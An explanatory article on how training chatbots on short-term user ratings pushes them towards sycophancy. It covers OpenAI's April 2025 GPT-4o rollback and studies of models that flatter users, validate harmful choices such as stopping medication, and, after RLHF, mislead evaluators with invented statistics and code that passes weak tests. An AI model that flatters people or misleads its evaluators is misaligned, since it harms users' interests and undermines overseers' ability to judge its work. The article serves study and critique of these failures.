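# How training on short-term user ratings can distort a chatbot's personality

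## How a chatbot is trained on human ratings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Developers shape how these models talk partly by using people's ratings. Some raters are contractors who follow a rulebook, and others are ordinary users who tap a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart while they chat, or pick the better of two answers. A short-term rating is one given during or just after a conversation. It takes a second or two and reflects how an answer struck someone before they had a chance to act on it. A model trained to earn such ratings can become more flattering, agreeable or effusive by default, even with people who never rated anything.

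### From web text to conversation

The developer first pre-trains the model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, adjusting the model until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The resulting base model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began.

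The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on requests paired with good answers, and only the answers count towards its error. Tülu 3 405B, a model that went through this stage and later ones, completes the same line about 2006 with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern for early chatbots, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Lambert estimates that more recent models use around a million. Other language models now generate most of these examples.

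In imitation training, each example gives the model one answer to copy, token by token, but doesn't show which of two decent answers a reader would prefer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The developer first trains a reward model on human judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts for the first step and 31,000 for the second.

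### Turning judgements into a score

The stored record of which answers people rated well or chose over others is the preference data. From it the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number for a whole answer. The standard way to fit that number is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B):

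P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change the result. If 60 out of 100 people choose A over B, the formula matches that share when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. For an 80:20 split, the difference would be ln 4, or about 1.39, and for an even split it would be zero.

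Training finds these values by minimising the average of −log P(the answer the person chose) over all the recorded choices. On the 60:40 data, this average is 0.69 for a difference of 0, 0.67 for a difference of 0.41, and 0.93 for a difference of 2. It is highest for a difference of 2 because the reward model then gives A an 88% chance of being chosen, but 40 of the 100 people chose B.

This process loses a good deal of information. The chosen answer may not be correct, since both may be wrong and one merely clearer. Raters sometimes record how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The 60:40 split also becomes one score for everybody, whether all 100 people had a slight preference or 60 firmly wanted a joke and 40 firmly did not.

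A click is a different sort of datum. A user who taps a heart has seen one answer and no alternative, so there is no difference to fit. The developer can train a classifier instead, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did at Meta with the heart reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. Their classifier takes in the recent conversation and the answer, and returns p, the probability that the answer will receive a heart. With y = 1 for a heart and y = 0 for none, the training loss is the binary cross-entropy:

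loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The training loss is small if p, the predicted probability that a user will heart an answer, was near 1 for an answer that got a heart or near 0 for one that didn't. After training, p can be used directly as a reward.

A message without a heart counts as a zero in this scheme. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, so many of the zeros must come from people who were satisfied with the answer. The chance of a heart also depends on the conversation. Someone who has just typed "thank you, you saved my evening" is more likely to give a heart whatever the chatbot says next. In a pairwise comparison, both answers follow the same message, so the effect of the user's mood cancels out of the difference in scores, r(A) − r(B). A classifier is trained on single answers from different conversations, so it has to separate the effect of mood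 from the quality of the answer. If warm sign-offs appear mostly in conversations that were already going well, it may wrongly attribute the hearts to the sign-offs.

### Training against the score

During the reinforcement-learning stage, the chatbot can be thought of as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The developer has it answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

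The score usually combines several sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a set of reward signals, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. An April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added thumbs-up data to the mix. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

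A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and a policy that pursues it without restraint ends up with answers that score well and serve people badly (overoptimisation). Developers therefore put a price on moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

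expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)] over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as answers that were rare under π₀ become common under π. The second term is called the KL penalty.

β stands for optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the cheaper the drift and the harder training pushes towards high reward. Lambert, like many engineers, multiplies the penalty by β instead of dividing by it, so in his formulas a large β holds the model closer to its start. The letter means the reverse there.

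If the policy could take any form at all, the best solution would have an exact expression:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Take answers A and B again, with rewards 0.41 apart, and a starting model that writes each of them half the time. At β = 1 the trained policy writes A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 5 it writes A 88% of the time, and at β = 10, 98%. Nobody's opinion has changed between the first figure and the last. Real training only approximates the formula, but the direction of the effect is the same.

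Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model. The developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. N, like β, sets how strongly the reward model influences the answers. If a model opens half its answers with a compliment, and the reward model always scores those answers higher, the best of four answers will open with a compliment 94% of the time. The only exception is when all four answers lack a compliment, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening.

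Best-of-N does not change the model when it is applied while the chatbot is in use. A developer can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers, a method called rejection sampling, which makes the selection part of the model. Han and colleagues train in much this way, in repeated rounds with N = 4 and a KL penalty. Other methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but any leaning in the preference data still reaches the chatbot.

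### Who supplies the judgements

Paid annotators are expensive and work from long written instructions. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early material unusable. Hiring annotators gives the developer control over how answers are rated, because it can tell them to check facts or to mark down padding. But Lambert observes that the instructions often don't cover flattery, because nobody thinks to include it.

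Users click and react without instructions, and each person applies their own standard for their own reasons. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers, and the public comparison site Arena collects such votes from its visitors. These votes have the same form as annotators' data, so the Bradley-Terry formula can be applied to them directly, but the voters are still users judging on the spot.

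Usage data reflects users' opinions less directly than ratings do. A developer can track whether people continue a conversation, ask for the answer again, close the tab or come back the next day. But people don't do these things to rate the chatbot, and a long conversation may mean that the user was delighted or that the chatbot failed five times to answer the same question.

AI judges are language models that compare answers, often against written principles. They cost little and work at any scale, but they have known faults. GPT-4, for example, tended to score long answers and text resembling its own too highly. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

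User feedback is attractive partly because it is free, apart from the cost of storing it. It is also plentiful. Even if users give a heart to only one message in a thousand, ten million messages yield ten thousand hearts. The feedback also comes from real use. Han and colleagues argue that experts following guidelines may not share the goals and values of the people a chatbot serves, and that the aim was never to satisfy annotators.

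Developers also have a technical reason to use ratings from a live chatbot's users. Preference data help most when they concern answers from the model being trained or a close relative, because every model has its own habits, and these ratings are always about the chatbot's own answers. They are often informative, too. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who ignored the ratings would lose evidence of failures that no annotator had thought to look for.

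### Default personality and sycophancy

A chatbot's default personality is the tone, warmth, candour and readiness to agree that it shows when nobody has asked for a particular manner. Its manner can change while the substance of its answers stays the same. Lambert shows how a small Llama model, fine-tuned to several different characters, responds when asked where to buy steroids. Every version declines, but one is sarcastic, one gently suggests healthier approaches, and one talks about rivers carving stone. Developers set part of the default personality on purpose, by describing the traits they want and training on answers that fit. Ratings also shape it, whether or not anyone planned it.

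Sycophancy is agreement, validation or praise that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. Suppose a user writes, "I make the minimum payment on my credit card every month, so I'm not being charged interest." A sycophantic chatbot replies, "Exactly, and good for you for staying on top of it!" The minimum payment avoids a late fee, but interest builds up on the rest. "Exactly" would have been the right reply if the user had written that paying the full balance on time normally avoids interest on purchases, so the word alone does not show whether a reply is sycophantic. A chatbot can also be friendly without being sycophantic. For example, "It's good that you never miss a payment, but the rest of the balance is still collecting interest" is warm and corrects the mistake.

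Shapira and colleagues limit their mathematical analysis to factual cases like this. They use prompts in which the user's stance is false and measure how far the answers endorse it. Broader definitions of sycophancy include emotional validation, reluctance to push back, and praise beyond what the work deserves, which are harder to identify. If someone plans to leave a steady job for a weak business idea and the chatbot calls it a bold move, no fact refutes the compliment, so somebody has to judge whether it served the user.

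Raters' liking for a certain manner can become a chatbot's default because the same manner suits many unrelated conversations. A fact about credit-card interest is relevant to very few conversations, while a compliment or a ready "yes" fits nearly all of them. When raters tend to prefer the warmer answer across thousands of topics, each such preference pushes the reward model towards warmth, but what it learns about content is spread over as many subjects as there are prompts. The same reward model then scores answers on cookery and on tax, and the same policy writes them, so the habit can spread to subjects that no rater saw. Early chat models showed symptoms of this, such as the stock opening "Certainly!", which Lambert lists among the common signs of excessive optimisation. Unless they ask for a blunter chatbot, users get the manner that won on average, including the 40 people in 100 who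 would have picked the other answer.

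## The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new default personality for ChatGPT to all users within two days, then had to reverse the change. The update was to GPT-4o, which had powered ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over that year. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a slight change in its manner affected many conversations. OpenAI published two posts that give the fullest first-hand account of the case, and they attribute the change partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

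### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. The release notes, which BGR quoted at the time, mention "subtle changes" meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

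OpenAI first responded to the flattery by changing the system prompt, which for about a day seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the launch prompt had had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". The programmer Simon Willison compared leaked copies of the two prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". But OpenAI later said that the instruction about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers thought it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap until OpenAI replaced the entire model, which would have been unnecessary if a bad instruction had been the only cause.

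### What users saw

Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies over the weekend. CNN (2025) reported that when one user described giving up their medication and going through a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT's reply began "I am so proud of you" and then honoured their journey. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, notes that OpenAI declined to comment on that case and that ChatGPT praised another user for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT answered that this wasn't wrong, only revealing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a joke business plan for selling excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called genius and worth a $30,000 investment.

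These examples show what the model could produce, but they are poor evidence of how often it did so. People post the most absurd answer they get, a screenshot can leave out earlier instructions, and some users had started baiting the chatbot for fun. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update. The company did accept the general criticism, though, and wrote that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

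The toaster and medication examples pose different problems. Whoever invented the toaster story probably wanted a laugh, and a chatbot that plays along does them no harm. Someone who has stopped taking prescribed medicine may be in danger, and in that case the reply that pleases them most is a bad one.

### How OpenAI explained it

OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. As a result, the model was "overly supportive but disingenuous".

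On 2 May OpenAI explained how it had trained the update. Its engineers usually test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one model. This time the merged changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, included better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't say what the primary signal consists of.

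On this account, the thumbs data could do damage in two ways. Users sometimes rate the more agreeable answer higher, so the new signal pushed the model towards agreement. Adding a signal to a weighted sum also reduces the relative influence of the existing signals, even if their weights don't change.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no ablation, an experiment that retrains the same model with one ingredient left out. Training a version with the new memory and data but without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have shown how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the ratings caused nearly all of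 the flattery or mattered only in combination with the other changes.

Later reporting is more definite about the cause. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes several teams meeting in an improvised war room on the Monday of the rollback to examine the update's components. They concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This supports the account in OpenAI's posts, but it is the same company's finding told by its staff, and the article reports no measurements either.

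### Why the release checks let it through

OpenAI describes four kinds of check for an update like this one. It runs two others, adversarial testing and tests for catastrophic misuse, only on frontier models and risky new products.

OpenAI's offline evaluations are sets of test questions, run before any user tries the model, that cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results, including those for behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy for use in release decisions. A flattering model can do well on many tests if few of the questions require it to disappoint the person asking. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The omission is odd because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged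 sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user, and the person who wanted praise for stopping their medication was not malicious. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health, and it reports no concerns from those tests. It does not explain why they missed the kind of reply that users were posting two days later. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

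Experienced model designers also talked to the new version, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had not explicitly asked these testers to check for it, and some of them worried more about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a sharper objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team had found the new version off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these accounts are accurate, the testers had identified the fault before launch, which is more than OpenAI concedes in its post. The post is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and parts of the newspaper's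 version come from anonymous sources, so the public record doesn't establish how clear the warning was.

The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between two answers, and patterns of use with those of other users. Engineers had built many candidate updates but tested only a handful on users, choosing those with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nobody has published the size of either effect. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

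Of the four checks, the A/B test was the least suited to catching flattery. OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups to decide whether HH was an improvement. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model passes such a test because it flatters. The return rate is less circular because it doesn't depend on ratings, but it is ambiguous, since people come back to a chatbot that solves their problems and may also come back to one that flatters them.

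OpenAI had good test scores and contented users, but a few experts were uneasy about the model. OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the judgment of people who had talked to the model. OpenAI hadn't yet built a test for sycophancy, so the experts had no score to weigh against the other results.

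### What OpenAI promised

On 29 April, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy, and build more guardrails for honesty. It was also revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not define that satisfaction or say how it would measure it. Users would be able to choose among several default personalities and adjust a conversation with real-time feedback, because OpenAI believed no single default could suit 500 million people. The company was also exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults.

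Three days later it added a list of changes to the release process:

- Problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Evaluations of sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing count for more in the final decision.
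- OpenAI will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It will announce even subtle updates, together with their known limitations.

The first of these would have made the most difference in April, when testers had already objected but had no authority to stop the release. Its effect depends on OpenAI, which still makes the decision itself and set no threshold for how serious a qualitative warning has to be. OpenAI did not promise in either post to remove thumbs ratings from training, and in the second it called the signal "often useful".

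### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI rolled back HH to a version from late March that staff called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

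If OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal in April, it can explain the jump in sycophancy from GG to HH, but not the sycophancy that GG already had. The company's statements leave some doubt about the date. Its first post describes learning from thumbs data as a routine part of shaping its models, while the second says the April update added a reward signal based on that data. Willison was surprised to see the signal described as new, because ChatGPT had been collecting thumbs ratings for a couple of years.

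GPT-4o had already been learning from users' quick judgements in another way. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". According to extracts published by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Prerelease versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users loved them. Engineers kept relying on the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

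Choices between paired answers are also short-term ratings, so the reporting suggests that OpenAI had been training on such ratings for some time and that the April signal added to an existing tendency to flatter. No published experiment tests this interpretation, and the newspaper's sources for the method were anonymous.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users were upset, and some found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Willison highlighted a comment from a user who depended on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance, and whose work suffered with GPT-5. OpenAI quickly restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. It later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work over and had preferred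 GPT-4o's style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

These protests complicate the idea that users enjoyed the flattery in the moment but disliked it on reflection. Many of the protesters had used the model for months and some were paying for it, so they weren't reacting on impulse. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt and helping him manage chronic pain, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The same report quotes the Human Line Project, a victim-support group that had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. The protesters and the people in these cases came forward on their own, so their accounts don't show how common either experience was. In October 2025, Altman told users that some people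 loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want.

By then OpenAI had released the selectable personalities it had promised, such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". But it still faced commercial pressure. That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Turley also linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

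OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers can still reach it through the company's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The public reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because by then only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials inside the company also gave as a reason that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it.

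### The lawsuits

GPT-4o is also involved in a growing number of lawsuits. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed that July, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the model validated his delusions during a manic episode to keep him engaged.

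HH was in general use for only about four days. The lawsuits mostly concern longer periods, such as the 18 months of conversations in the case IBTimes UK reports, so they are largely about GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour. They add little to what is known about the thumbs signal used in the April update.

On 14 October 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI, chiefly over claims that it had presented its products as safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, Arizona alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic". OpenAI replied that it has built protections many other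 AI products lack and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The published evidence on the April update does not fully support the states' claim about intent. OpenAI says it chose a version that test users liked despite its expert testers' reservations, and employees say that version made people come back more often. A company could make that choice because it wanted dependent users, or because it thought the product was better if users liked it and came back. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong gave the New York Times the second explanation, saying that people's return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

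## What a short-term rating measures and what it misses

When OpenAI says that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, it treats their behaviour as a measure of how well the chatbot serves them. Developers who train on thumbs-ups make a similar assumption, but ratings can mislead them for four reasons. Few users rate answers, and those who do may not be typical. People like answers that agree with them. The consequences of an answer usually come after the rating. Raters also can't see every error, or everything a chatbot does on their behalf. Researchers have studied the preference for agreement and the overlooked errors in some depth, but there is much less public evidence on who rates answers and on the later consequences.

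### Who clicks

Clicking the heart on Meta AI is voluntary, and people with strong feelings have more reason to do it, so the hearts don't come from a random sample of users. If they did, their rarity would do little harm. Suppose 10,000 people receive a gushing answer, which 3,000 love and 7,000 find slightly irritating. If one in 100 of those who love it clicks thumbs-up and one in 1,000 of the others clicks thumbs-down, the developer gets 30 thumbs-ups and 7 thumbs-downs. The answer has 81% approval, although 70% of readers found it slightly irritating. With a hundred times as many users and the same click rates, approval would still be 81%.

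These numbers are invented. Real ones would require records of people who saw an answer and didn't rate it, which only the companies have. The direction of the error is also uncertain. Annoyed users may be more likely to click than pleased ones, in which case an effusive answer would look worse than it is. A developer could find out by asking a random sample of users for ratings and comparing those with the voluntary ones.

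### Why agreement earns good ratings

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that people favour answers that agree with them. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tended to praise an argument more if the user claimed to like it, give up correct answers when the user doubted them, and repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. All had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' choices between two answers.

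They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the crowdworker's choice from those comparisons:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃]))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the difference in reward split into named parts. It predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

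Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer a crowdworker would choose, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger one. Each feature had a modest effect, changing an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points, which would turn an even split into 56 to 44. Crowdworkers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

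Those two preferences conflict when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they selected a persuasive sycophantic reply from 4,096 samples. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply above even these corrections 45% of the time.

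Both percentages describe a reward model's choices. Crowdworkers who compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections tended to choose the corrections, though less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They could not check claims online. They also weren't the people who held the mistaken beliefs, so they could choose a correction without admitting they were wrong.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to repeat a user's wrong answer or attribution. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated attributions became more common, as did feedback slanted towards the user's taste. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

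A further comparison isolates the reward model's role more clearly. The researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and told the assistant to ignore any misconceptions. The same reward model then consistently picked less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones, but gave truth too little weight without the request.

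Personal advice is harder to study, because no fact settles who was right in a family quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how readily 11 models take the user's side. On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Across all the study's material, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The measure excludes answers that neither clearly endorse nor clearly reject the action, which made up about 70% of a typical model's answers to general advice questions.

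Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four such forum posts and read a reply that took either their side or the side of the forum's readers. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take one stance or the other. Participants then rated themselves and the reply. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales (the trust scales run from 0 to 7).

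| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
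| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People consistently preferred the reply that took their side, but the alternative was harsh. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the instructions used in the live chats. The comparison model had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so in some cases that verdict was probably unfair and a low rating was reasonable. They didn't include a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as mild approval. The ratings therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not whether they would prefer it to a reply that sympathised and then asked how the other person saw the conflict.

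Participants also don't seem to have recognised the flattery. They called the sycophantic and disapproving models objective or fair about equally often. Someone who believes they behaved well will tend to judge a reply that agrees with them to be more accurate, so a high rating may reflect an honest mistake about quality. Ratings also depend on things outside the text. In the second experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who thought the same words came from an AI.

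### Consequences that come after the rating

The user with the credit card, told "Exactly, and good for you", might well have tapped the thumbs-up. The statement showing the interest arrives weeks later, after the thumbs-up has entered the preference data as a success. This delay favours flattery over correction, because the rating reflects how pleasant a reply is to read but not its later effects. It can also hide other faults, as when someone rates a cheerful but useless recipe before trying it.

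The last two rows of the table come closest to measuring the effects of the advice in these experiments. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated it higher, but they also came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In their letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who talked to the disapproving version. A developer who saw only the quality ratings would conclude that the sycophantic version was the better adviser.

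But people stated these intentions minutes after the conversation, and Cheng and colleagues did not follow up to see who apologised or whether it helped. In the imagined disputes, the forum's readers had found the writer at fault, so an apology was probably warranted. Nobody had independently judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have owed no apology.

### Errors that raters miss

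Raters who want the truth can still fail to find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people approve a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen correctly between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements.

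The models learned from rewards that imitated human judgement. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a comparison site now called Arena, and another on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

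After training, evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. The clearest result comes from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
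| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained on verdicts, counting both right and wrong answers, which is worse than random guessing. They hadn't become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

Training made the models better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the reading model might argue for one option and then switch to the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it backed them with invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. The programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions, which was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests. Its faulty programs often passed every test. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong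 answers misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

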